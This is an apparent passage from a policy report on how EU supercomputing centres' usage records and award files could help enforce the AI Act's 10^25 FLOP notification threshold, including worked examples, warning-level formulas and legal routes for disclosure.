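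With a limit like that, a handful of projects at each centre would have extra work, and those teams need much of the same information to calculate their own compute totals. Only those projects would benefit, but they include the ones where an error in matching jobs to models could change the legal result.

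## When a provider knows the threshold will be met

Once an auditor knows which jobs belong to a model, the records give a running total of the compute the model has used. The notification deadline often depends on an earlier date, the day the provider could tell how much compute the model would use.

### What starts the two weeks

In the European Commission's online text of Article 52(1), the two-week notification period can start either when the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when "it becomes known" that it will. Two weeks is the outer limit because the provider must notify "without delay", so a team that holds a firm estimate for thirteen days before sending it may be in breach.

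The article does not specify who has to know, but the European Commission takes it to be the provider. Under its guidelines, a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely. This standard requires less than knowledge in the everyday sense. A team that sees a 60% chance of crossing does not know that it will cross, yet the guidelines would probably cover it. Erben and colleagues had asked for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty", but the guidelines attach no probability to "reasonably likely". A provider could fairly argue in court that the Commission has read the article too broadly.

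Recital 112 of the Act supports the Commission's reading. It states that training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. On a public supercomputer, that allocation is the award of node-hours, and the centre has a dated copy of the award. The award therefore bears much more directly than a total of hours used on whether the provider knew the threshold would be met.

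The guidelines set out a procedure for applying the recital. Before starting the large pre-training run, the provider should estimate the cumulative training compute it will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should closely monitor both its actual and its expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, so tracking only the hours already used is not enough.

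In the notification, the provider gives its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It sends the notification to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission requires for such documents.

Some providers will cross the threshold without expecting to. This seems most likely when the provider's estimate left out some compute, such as that used to generate private synthetic data, or when later fine-tuning used more than planned. The two-week period then starts no later than when the threshold is crossed.

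The date the model crossed the threshold matters even when the provider foresaw it. Under the guidelines, the duties that come with systemic risk, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks, apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider failed to notify and the Commission designates the model much later. Usage records are a poor guide to when the provider should have notified, but they could help the Commission work out when these other duties began.

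### Six stages of knowledge

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six stages, which they call knowledge points. At each stage, the provider can predict the final compute more accurately than at the one before. The table adds the document that a public centre is likely to hold at each stage. The match is approximate because centres' procedures differ.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the provider knows | Likely document at the centre |
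|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, most compute it could get | None, or an early enquiry |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Application for machine time |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Technical review of the application |
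| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved hardware | Award |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of real compute use | First large jobs |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total | Final report |

The study recommends notification when the provider commits its resources. By then the configuration is final and the scaling experiments have shown how efficiently the model trains, so the estimate is fairly reliable, but the provider has not yet used most of the compute. Notification during infrastructure planning would give a regulator up to a year to prepare, but the figures may change completely. Notification after training would provide an exact figure but come too late to prevent anything. The experts concede that their choice leaves regulators little time.

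Erben and colleagues' timings are rough. The table in their study puts the commitment of resources at days to two weeks before training, while the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. They had little public information and relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They also warn that timelines vary considerably between organisations.

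Public centres complicate the recommended stage, because the award and the final configuration can be months apart. A company that owns its cluster can reserve the machines once its engineers have settled the design, but a team that needs a public machine usually has to apply in a competition and wait for a decision. The EUROPA consortium, for example, won its award in June 2026 for a model planned for 2027. If it had not yet decided the number of training tokens or of active parameters per token, it could not know from the award alone whether the model would cross the threshold. Its two weeks would start when it settled on a configuration that would cross it.

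The experts list what a provider should be able to supply at this stage:

- the hardware assigned to each phase of training
- the expected utilisation and number format
- the method and assumptions behind the estimate
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timetable with milestones

A centre would normally have the hardware and the requested period on file, and it could ask for the expected utilisation and number format on its application form.

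If the shortest planned run would use 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the longest 1.2 × 10^25, the provider knows only that it might cross the threshold. Under the guidelines' wording, whether that counts as knowing the threshold will be met depends on how likely the longer run is, which only the team can judge. A centre that has awarded enough hours for the longer run has a reason to ask the team about it.

None of the six stages covers a change of plan during training. At a public centre, such a change often leads to a separate written request for more time.

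### A run extended on day 50

This hypothetical case uses figures from Apertus. A team plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 GPUs of the same type as those in Alps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. At that efficiency, the team's run would take 61 days with all 4,096 GPUs running continuously. Its estimated compute is well below the threshold, so the team starts training without notifying the Commission.

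On day 50 the model is still improving, and the team decides to train it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The team asks the centre for another 3.6 million GPU-hours, or 900,000 node-hours. The planned training compute rises to 24/15 of the original total, about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Day | Event | GPU-hours used | FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Team extends the run and requests more time | 4.9 million | 5.5 × 10^24 |
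| 61 | Original run would have ended | 6.0 million | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 64 | Last day to notify | 6.3 million | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 91 | Model crosses the threshold | 8.9 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 98 | Extended run ends | 9.6 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The duty to notify begins on day 50, when the team learns that its plan will take the model past the threshold. The two-week deadline falls on day 64. The model does not cross the threshold until day 91, so a regulator who waited for the usage total to reach 10^25 would find out almost four weeks after the provider should have reported it.

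The usage total on day 50 is also the same as it would have been under the original plan. The job records don't distinguish the two plans until day 61, when the run fails to stop. The request for more time does distinguish them, and it is dated. An official who knows the run's efficiency so far can convert the 3.6 million GPU-hours into about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and add this to the original estimate to get the new total the same day.

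By the Commission's short formula, the extended run uses only 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold on day 97. The choice of formula moves the crossing by six days but does not change the deadline. It would matter more for a smaller extension, because at 23 trillion tokens the short formula gives a total just below the threshold, while the measured operations per token give a total above it.

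Training runs lose time in practice, which widens the gap between the notification deadline and the day the run crosses the threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that repeating the training of Apertus 70B would take about 90 days with overheads. At that pace, the extended run would cross the threshold on about day 134. A centre may also need its machine for another project. According to Xu and colleagues, another project's workload took over the whole of Alps for about two weeks during the work on Apertus 1.5. A pause of that length would move the crossing in the faster version from day 91 to day 105, but the team would still have had to notify by day 64.

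The provider could object that on day 50 it had only asked for the hours, and did not know it would cross the threshold until the centre agreed. That is reasonable if centres often refuse such requests. If the centre took three weeks to decide, the team would know on day 71 and have until day 85, which is still before the crossing. The team may also have settled on 24 trillion tokens at a meeting on day 40 and taken ten days to fill in the form. The request shows that the team was planning a crossing by day 50, but not when the plan began.

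A team requests more time only if it needs to. If the centre had awarded 10 million GPU-hours at the outset, the team could have extended the run without asking anyone. It could also have moved the last part of the training to its own cluster. If the centre made smaller awards and renewed them in stages, its files would record more of these decisions, but researchers would find it harder to plan a long run.

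### Large awards for many models

An award of computing time can also suggest that a model will cross the threshold when it never does. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, had more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. At the 32% utilisation of Apertus 70B, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who assigned the whole award to one model would expect a notification. But according to the Apertus press release, the award also supported research on other foundation models for particular subject areas. The original Apertus 70B used about two thirds of the threshold compute.

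Hardware reservations can mislead in the same way. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues describe a reservation that grew from about 150 to 600 nodes as the main work began. The team shared it between two models and related projects, including preparation for later stages of training. The larger model ran on 512 nodes and the smaller on 256, so the reservation could not hold both at once. An observer who saw only the number of reserved nodes might have concluded that a single run had quadrupled in size.

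An award that is large for a centre can be small relative to the threshold. Lucie 7B is an open language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the French national supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), its pre-training took 574,564 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips over about three months, roughly 5% of what that part of the machine supplies in a year. Even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, those hours could supply at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Applied to the model's 2.3 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. A rule that flagged every project using 5% of a machine's annual H100 hours would have flagged Lucie even though it was well below the threshold.

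Asking applicants to divide their request by model would prevent most of these mistakes. The form needs one line for each model the team plans to train, giving its size, number of training tokens and hours. The centre would then compare the largest model, rather than the whole award, with the threshold. Research teams often cannot predict how many models they will train, so some of the hours would go into an unassigned pool. The centre should ask about the pool only if adding it to the largest model's hours would be enough to reach the threshold.

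### Fast runs

At Apertus's pace, a regulator has months between the start of a run and the crossing. A larger machine can shorten this to days. At 50% of its 16-bit peak, the whole of JUPITER, with 24,000 GPUs, delivers

24,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

or about 10^24 FLOP a day. It would reach the threshold in about 10 days. At 30% utilisation it would need about 16.

If a provider completed its estimate the day before such a run began, it could cross the threshold on day 10 and still be within the two-week notification period. Only the words "without delay" would oblige it to notify sooner. If the provider failed to foresee the crossing, the two weeks would run until day 24, by which time the training might well be over.

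Grant limits make such a run unlikely for now. The maximum JUPITER grant of 880,000 GPU-hours in the Czech presentation would keep the whole machine busy for a day and a half. EUROPA might receive roughly 5 million GPU-hours there, which would last nearly nine days, but a centre with many other users would have little reason to let one project use them so fast. A centre might still allow it, since one workload occupied Alps for two weeks. If that workload had been a language model training at 32% utilisation on all of the machine's 10,752 GH200 chips, it would have performed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the threshold.

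A centre can hardly clear thousands of nodes for one project without planning it with the team beforehand. For a run that takes up a whole machine, the reservation would therefore give a regulator more notice than any measurement taken during the run.

### Warning levels and false alarms

A centre could set a warning level, a share of the threshold at which it asks the team for an up-to-date estimate. The right level depends on the speed of the run and on how often the centre checks. If the warning has to come at least two weeks before the crossing, the highest workable level is

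W = 1 − (14 + k) × F / 10^25

where F is the number of FLOP the run performs each day and k the number of days between checks. The model can reach the level just after a check, so the centre may not notice until k days later. The table applies the formula to several runs.

| Run | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Daily checks | Weekly checks | Monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 GPUs, Apertus efficiency | 91 | 83% | 77% | 51% |
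| 6,000 JUPITER GPUs at 30% | 65 | 77% | 68% | 32% |
| 12,000 JUPITER GPUs at 30% | 33 | 54% | 35% | Impossible |
| 24,000 JUPITER GPUs at 30% | 16 | 8% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 24,000 JUPITER GPUs at 50% | 10 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a warning at the first job could come too late to give two weeks' notice. A single warning level for all centres would therefore work badly. Jean Zay's entire H100 partition of 1,456 GPUs would need about nine months at 30% utilisation to reach the threshold, so monthly checks would be enough there, but not on JUPITER.

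Frequent checks also reduce false alarms, because they allow a higher warning level. The original Apertus 70B run ended at 67% of the threshold. It would have triggered a warning around day 47 under monthly checks with a warning level of 51%, but not under weekly checks with a level of 77%. The scheduler already records the data, so a centre could easily automate a daily or weekly total.

These levels assume that the centre knows how efficiently the job runs. If it assumed 50% utilisation for the Apertus run, which achieves 32%, it would estimate that the run reached the 77% level on day 44 and the threshold on day 57. Both dates come before the original run would have ended, so the centre would see the same warning whether or not the team had extended its plan. If the team reports tokens processed, the centre can measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

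Even a well-calibrated warning based on hours used can come after the legal deadline. In the extended run, the total reaches 77% on about day 70, three weeks before the crossing but six days after the provider should have notified. To catch the change of plan, the centre also has to track expected use. It could add the hours used to the hours still available to the project and convert the sum to FLOP at the efficiency measured so far. In the invented case, this projection would jump from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP on the day the centre granted the extra hours.

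The projection will also produce false alarms, since teams do not always use all their hours, and some hours go to other models. A false alarm causes little trouble if the centre only writes to the team to ask for its latest estimate, which the team should already have if it follows the guidelines. Contacting the AI Office directly would be a more serious step, and the centre would need a legal basis for it.

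### Training with no single starting point

The two-week rule is easiest to apply when a provider plans and carries out one large run. Erben and colleagues expect such runs to become less common. Some providers may update their models continuously, so that compute builds up gradually with no clear start or end. Others may use large amounts of compute to improve an existing model through synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Because they don't have to design a new architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments, they can go from a decision to a finished model much faster.

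For continuous training, the experts suggest that a provider should notify when it commits to a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period. They do not propose a length for this period. Any programme that continues indefinitely will eventually cross the threshold, so a ten-year period would cover almost every provider, while a one-month period might leave no time to prepare.

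The Apertus models could reach the threshold through repeated training, without another large run. Apertus 1.5 70B has used about 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including about 1.1 × 10^24 from its own continued training. Two more rounds of that size, each using about 11% of the threshold, would bring the total to about 1.007 × 10^25 before any fine-tuning. The main stages of the first round took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, compared with about 6 million for the original run, and ran at roughly half its utilisation. The team would have to notify when it adopted a plan for both further rounds or, if it planned them one at a time, when it decided to carry out the later one.

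A public centre awards hours for a fixed period, so a team has to apply again when its hours run out, and each application can be an occasion to repeat the estimate. This is an advantage over training continuously on a private cluster, where a team may never record a decision to continue. The centre would have to ask on the form how much compute had already been used to train the starting weights, including work done elsewhere. Without that figure, an application for the round that crosses the threshold would look like a request for about a tenth of the threshold.

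## Who may hand over, demand or audit the records

A centre may be able to project that a training run will cross the threshold, but the AI Office can use that projection only if someone may lawfully pass it on. The provider can attach the centre's figures to its notification, or the Commission can demand them. The centre or the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking can report them without being asked, and independent experts or the centre's staff can alert the AI Office.

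### A centre's statement in the provider's notification

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a notifying provider is asked for its FLOP estimate and the method behind it, but not for GPU-hours, job records or anyone else's confirmation. Rounding the estimate to two significant figures can hide whether a model close to the threshold has passed it. A provider with an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly the threshold.

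Erben and colleagues recommended that the notification contain enough evidence for the authority to validate the estimate. They also considered a voluntary scheme in which cloud providers would ask a company for its data as proof of compliance, and the company could refuse. A public centre could do the same. In the invented example, where a team extends its run on day 50, the centre could state on day 64 that the project had used 6.3 million GPU-hours and had 3.3 million left. If the team supplied the chip's peak 16-bit speed and a measured utilisation of 32%, an official could recalculate the planned total as about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

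The Act also requires providers to keep a technical file, which the AI Office can request. Annex XI, as quoted by Erben and colleagues, requires the file to include the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may derive it from the computing resources. An energy figure derived this way can't serve as a check on the GPU-hours, because it is calculated from them.

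Providers of many models trained on public machines may not have to keep this file, because the Act's open-source exemption covers it. A provider that says its open model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train therefore has no duty to keep the document that would help an official check the claim. The Commission could still ask how the provider calculated the figure, but the provider might have to reconstruct it from old logs.

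A provider that wants to avoid notifying won't submit a centre's statement. The statement is more useful to a provider that needs to show it is below the threshold. If that provider's run used 2 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, a signed total from the centre would be enough to show this, provided that no training took place elsewhere.

The centre's usage records could also help when a provider notifies the European Commission but disputes that its model has systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises such providers to submit the number of parameters and training examples. An official could use these to estimate the training compute from the model's architecture, then compare the estimate with the hours the centre recorded.

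### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a provider's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which the provider or its representative must supply. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can't use this power against a centre that only supplies machine time. The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, also went to providers.

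The Commission has broader powers to obtain information under other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, it can also require information from other businesses and professionals that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. Under competition law, it can question companies that are not themselves under suspicion. The legislators had these precedents and gave the Commission a narrower power in the AI Act, so a court would be unlikely to interpret Article 91 as covering a computing centre.

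The Commission can still get much of the data through the provider. Project members can list their own jobs with Slurm's sacct command, so the Commission could ask for every job under the project's accounts, including the duplicates that a standard query leaves out. The provider could edit that list before sending it. A signed export from the centre would prevent this, and the Commission could ask the provider to obtain one. It is less clear whether a provider must supply a document it doesn't yet hold, although a team could hardly claim that it couldn't get its own usage totals.

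The European Commission can fine a provider that gives false answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider reports 5 million GPU-hours and the centre later volunteers a record showing 9 million, the Commission could fine the provider for its answer without first proving that the model crossed the threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it requested is insufficient, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can demand access to the model, including source code, but again only from the provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing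 Act* page.

These rules extend access to model weights and to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. Hosting normally means running a finished model for its users, which the supercomputer that trained it may never do. The European Commission can also demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Those employees can log in at the centre and query their jobs, so the Commission might argue that it can demand this access too. The argument seems weak, because the power concerns access to the model, and the centre could still refuse to let an outsider use a project member's account.

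The AI Office could also use an evaluation to count the model's parameters from its weights. If the training software stored step counts and job numbers in its saved states, the Office could estimate the number of training tokens and learn which jobs to ask about.

Article 91 might cover the records of a centre that is part of the provider. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the whole consortium as the provider. ETH Zurich runs CSCS and helped to develop Apertus. If ETH Zurich were the provider of a later model above the threshold, a request to it would cover its own computing centre's records, though these would not come from an independent party.

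The European Commission can still fine a provider long after some records have been deleted. It has five years from the conduct, or from its end if the conduct continued. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time in court. If a centre deletes telemetry after a year, the utilisation data will be gone long before the limit expires. The AI Office can ask a centre to preserve its records, but Article 91 gives it no power to require this.

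### Reports from the centre or the Joint Undertaking

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking already requires audits of machine time. Its governing regulation, Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, says that its hosting agreement with each centre must cover how the centre accounts for access time and a certified audit procedure for operating costs and users' access times. Each year the centre must also send the Joint Undertaking's governing board an audit report and data on the use of access time in the previous year.

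These audits exist because the EU pays for part of the machines and receives a share of the time in return. They can certify that a project held the hardware for the hours on its account, but they don't certify what it trained or what share of peak performance its jobs delivered. A project with 5 million audited GPU-hours on JUPITER could therefore be above or below the threshold.

An annual report also comes too late for the two-week deadline. If a team had to notify in April 2027, its hours would appear in the report the centre submits in early 2028. The audit would be more useful in a later dispute, because a provider would find it hard to challenge hours that a certified procedure had confirmed.

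The Commission represents the EU on the governing board, so it receives the annual data as a funder. It is unclear whether the AI Office could use them for supervision. If the data broke usage down by project, a large total could justify sending the provider a request under Article 91. But the regulation also obliges host centres to protect personal data, trade secrets and professional secrecy, and users gave their information to obtain computing time. The Joint Undertaking could more easily justify this use if its access terms mentioned it.

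The EuroHPC regulation is older than the AI Act, and its list of compulsory terms doesn't mention training compute. A 2024 amendment created AI Factories, which give AI companies, especially smaller ones, computing time and support on EuroHPC machines. This brought more model developers to the supercomputing centres, but the amendment doesn't require the centres to report on them.

Individual calls for applications can go further. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, for example, requires full alignment with the AI Act, which includes the duty to notify. This condition binds the winner, but a general promise to obey the law doesn't by itself permit a centre to disclose the winner's usage.

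As far as the AI Act is concerned, a centre may also write to the AI Office on its own initiative. A centre that reports a user should expect the user to find out, because the European Commission's procedural rules treat anyone who supplies documents voluntarily as having agreed that the provider under investigation may get access to them. Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the provider can obtain every document mentioned in them, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions.

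The formal complaint procedures don't suit a centre. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is for complaints about AI systems, the products built on models, and the Commission accepts complaints against model providers only from companies that build their own systems on the provider's model. A centre would have to send an ordinary letter and would have no right to a decision. The letter could breach the centre's duty of confidentiality to a user, and the centre faces no penalty for staying silent.

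### Alerts from the scientific panel and from staff

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), may send the Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert". It may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which include the compute threshold (RGPD, *Article 90*). The alert must describe the facts and the reasons, and may use information that the panel gathered on its own initiative (ai-act-law.eu), which could include a centre's usage figures.

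*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, 31 of 60, to issue an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the European Commission to request information, but only from a provider.

Suppose every step goes smoothly in the invented run. The centre contacts the panel on day 52, and the panel votes on day 62. The AI Office decides on day 76 and gives the provider two weeks to answer. The answer arrives on day 90, one day before the model crosses the threshold and 26 days after the provider should have notified.

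Confidentiality is also a problem. The European Commission binds the panel's members to secrecy, but it must publish the participants and conclusions of any hearing at which the panel gathers evidence. A centre that wanted to share a company's usage records would therefore have to do so in writing, and would need the same legal permission as it would to write to the AI Office.

Individual employees have stronger protection than the centre itself. The EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to infringements of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page shows. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, such as a centre's system administrators. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but the breach need not have happened yet if it is very likely to. If their report meets the directive's conditions, they aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality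 clause.

This protection under the directive covers AI Act reports only from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission, quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office's encrypted reporting channel opened before that date and covers providers of general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office must send confirmation within seven working days, say whether it is competent within 14, and give feedback within three months. The invented run would have ended by the three-month deadline, although the AI Office could act on a report before giving feedback.

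Staff at a centre would often lack the facts needed for a convincing report. An administrator can see that a project has used 7 million GPU-hours, but may not know how fully it used the GPUs, whether it is training one model or three, or whether the provider has already notified. If the team never places the model on the market, there may be no infringement to report. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports risks arising only from a model's internal use. Whistleblowing is probably more useful for exposing deliberate deception, such as a manager telling staff to split a run between accounts to hide its size.

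### Personal data, trade secrets and borders

The usernames and start times in a centre's job records are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so the centre needs a legal basis for sharing them. It collected them to run the machine and charge projects, and would have to show that the law allows or requires their use for a different purpose, enforcing the AI Act. Total hours for a large project normally don't identify anyone.

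Trade secrets are harder to separate out. A competitor may be able to infer from a company's GPU-hours how large its next model will be and when it might appear. EU law protects such information if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company above the threshold has to tell the Commission its compute total anyway, but one below it can fairly object that the centre would be revealing something the AI Act doesn't require the company to report.

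| Information at the centre | Use to the AI Office | Main legal obstacle | Safest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and GPU-hours per project | Upper limit on FLOP | Trade secrets | Centre |
| Hours awarded but not yet used, with dates | Projected total and evidence of when plans changed | Trade secrets | Centre |
| Usernames and start times of jobs | Linking jobs into one run | Personal data | Centre, with codes in place of names |
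| Power draw and chip activity | Estimate of utilisation | Trade secrets, in some cases | Centre |
| Job scripts and training logs | Model size and tokens processed | Trade secrets and personal data | Provider |

Article 78 of the AI Act protects information once the AI Office has it. On that basis, the European Commission promises to keep the data it obtains confidential, including business information and trade secrets. This protection doesn't release a centre from its obligations to users or from national rules on official secrecy.

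National law can restrict what a centre outside the EU hands over. Swiss criminal law prohibits making a business secret available to a foreign authority, so staff at CSCS would need the owner's consent before sending a company's usage figures to the AI Office. The Commission could instead demand the job list from the provider if the model is on the EU market. A new EU duty on computing companies would face the same limits on a larger scale. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and conclude that verification there would need cooperation with other governments or enforcement of EU law abroad.

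### A disclosure clause in the access terms

A centre could solve much of the confidentiality problem by asking for permission in advance. Its access terms could allow it to send limited usage data to the AI Office when a project nears the threshold. The company would consent by accepting the award, and that consent would deal with trade secrets. It can't replace the consent of individual employees, so the clause should cover project totals and leave out names.

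The clause would need a definition of "near". It could use the Commission's 30% margin, under which the true figure could be over the threshold if the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The centre would convert the hours used and the hours still available into FLOP, and add any compute used to produce the starting weights. If the total was above that level, it would ask the team for its own estimate or for proof that it had notified. The centre would write to the AI Office only if the team did not answer within two weeks, or gave an estimate above the threshold without proof of notification. It would send the chip type, the hours used, the hours remaining and the dates of the awards, with a copy to the provider.

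Apertus 1.5 70B, at about 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP, would barely trigger the question, and its team could settle the matter with its published token counts. In the invented run, the request for extra hours on day 50 would trigger the question. If the team ignored it, the centre would write to the AI Office on day 65, almost four weeks before the run crossed the threshold.

The main argument for the clause is that it covers a case no other route covers well. Article 91 doesn't apply to the centre, the annual audit is late, and a whistleblower takes a personal risk. The clause would affect very few projects, and a provider that had already notified would lose almost nothing. It would also leave a dated letter on file, so a provider that had received it could hardly claim later that it had no reason to check its compute total.

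The clause might drive users away, and projects close to the threshold are the most able to leave. Domyn, for example, already has a large cluster of its own. A company that disliked the clause could keep its largest run on its own machines, and the regulator would see less than it does now. There seems to be no evidence on how many users would do this. A provider above the threshold has to give the Commission its FLOP figure in any case, so an honest one would have only leaks left to worry about. A short, fixed list of the data to be shared should reduce that worry more than a general permission to "cooperate with authorities".

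Another objection is that the clause turns centres into supervisors. Their staff would have to judge whether a job was exploratory research or part of the main run, and a wrong judgement could damage a company's reputation. Researchers might also become guarded with support engineers, who need to know about a model to help train it efficiently. The clause could limit these harms by barring the centre from passing on anything its engineers learned while helping a team, and by requiring it to report hours without judging compliance.

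A duty to disclose may be better than a permission. If disclosure is optional, the centre's director has to decide whether each user deserves it, which is a supervisor's decision, and a centre that works closely with the provider would have a strong reason to delay. A centre that must send the same few figures whenever a team fails to answer has a task closer to bookkeeping. The Joint Undertaking could test such a rule on its own largest awards, while host countries decide separately about the computing time they allocate.

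Even a compulsory clause would not catch a provider that answers the letter with a false estimate, because the centre would have no reason to write to the AI Office. For a project like EUROPA, the centre also could not check how much compute the company used on its own cluster. The terms could let the centre keep the estimate and the matching usage record for ten years, normally the longest the Commission has to impose a fine. If the AI Office later asked the provider for its figures, it could compare them with the estimate given to the centre.

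## Public records compared with what private clouds report

A disclosure clause in a centre's access terms would cover only projects on public machines, but companies train most large language models on commercial clouds or in their own data centres. Clouds keep usage records very similar to those of public centres, so the public records are not a unique kind of check.

### What a cloud already knows

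Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they have to record who rented which hardware and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what else they store, using interviews with cloud companies and the privacy policies of large and small providers. The table compares its findings with the records a public centre typically holds.

| Information | Commercial cloud | Public centre |
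|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Institution, project leader, usernames |
| Hardware and hours | Billing records | Slurm job entries |
| Planned use | Often the total compute in the contract | Reviewed application and award |
| Power draw and traffic between nodes | Already collected | Varies by centre |
| Chip activity | Collected by some | Collected by some |
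| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Metered, sometimes billed | Not in the job entries |
| Code, data and model settings | Not normally inspected | Staff may see them when they help the team |

Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, which is also true of Slurm's job entries. Job entries don't show whether outside machines took part in the same training run. The traffic data could help, because a heavy exchange of data with those machines may mean that they did. Public centres may pay less attention to traffic than private clouds do. Coles and colleagues report that, during the Apertus campaign, outside internet companies raised the alarm about web crawling from CSCS's machines because it looked like an attack. CSCS has since updated its monitoring.

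An invoice may be better evidence than a public centre's balance. A cloud that bills too few hours loses money, and a customer billed for too many will complain, so both have a reason to catch errors. By contrast, CINECA could set eight days of usage to zero after a fault without losing any sales. But anyone can read the public centres' billing rules and error notices, while no major cloud publishes its exact procedure for measuring and invoicing usage.

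Cloud data also need converting into FLOP, with the same uncertainty about utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the Commission's figure for the chip's peak speed, about 38,000 would be enough. Heim and colleagues don't state the peak speed they assumed, so the source of the difference is unclear. A regulator would have to standardise such assumptions before comparing reports from different clouds.

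The study for the Joint Research Centre relies on this work when it suggests checking a provider's declared compute against cloud data. Lennart Heim co-wrote both publications, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the basic claim is modest, since a business that sells chip-hours must count them. Clouds have no reason to send the figures to regulators, who have no right to receive them.

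### Attempts to create a duty to report

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who buy very large amounts of compute. Banks already follow "know your customer" rules, which require them to verify clients' identities and report suspicious activity. A cloud provider would check a company's registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it), and would ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would also convert billed chip-hours into FLOP to see which customers were near the threshold.

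The contract often states the total compute, so a cloud could make these checks before training begins. If the customer later bought more, the cloud would have to finish the checks before the total reached the threshold. An order for extra chip-hours would therefore give the same early signal as a research team's request for more time on a public machine.

The history of banking shows how reporting by private companies can fail. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also to more evasion, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 daily reporting threshold.

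A developer could split a training run in the same way. Suppose a run needs about 3,800 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the developer rents them from three cloud providers in turn, for 30 days each. Each provider records 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. At this rate the customer would reach the threshold in three months, so each provider has a reason to ask where the run began and where it will continue. A customer who rents 3,800 chips for a month and then stops would have the same rate, so the rate can justify an inquiry but can't show that a run reached the threshold. The providers could share their records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers.

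The US government adopted parts of this idea in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models and from owners of very large computing clusters. It also told the department to make US clouds identify their foreign customers and report those who trained a large model. For general-purpose models the threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

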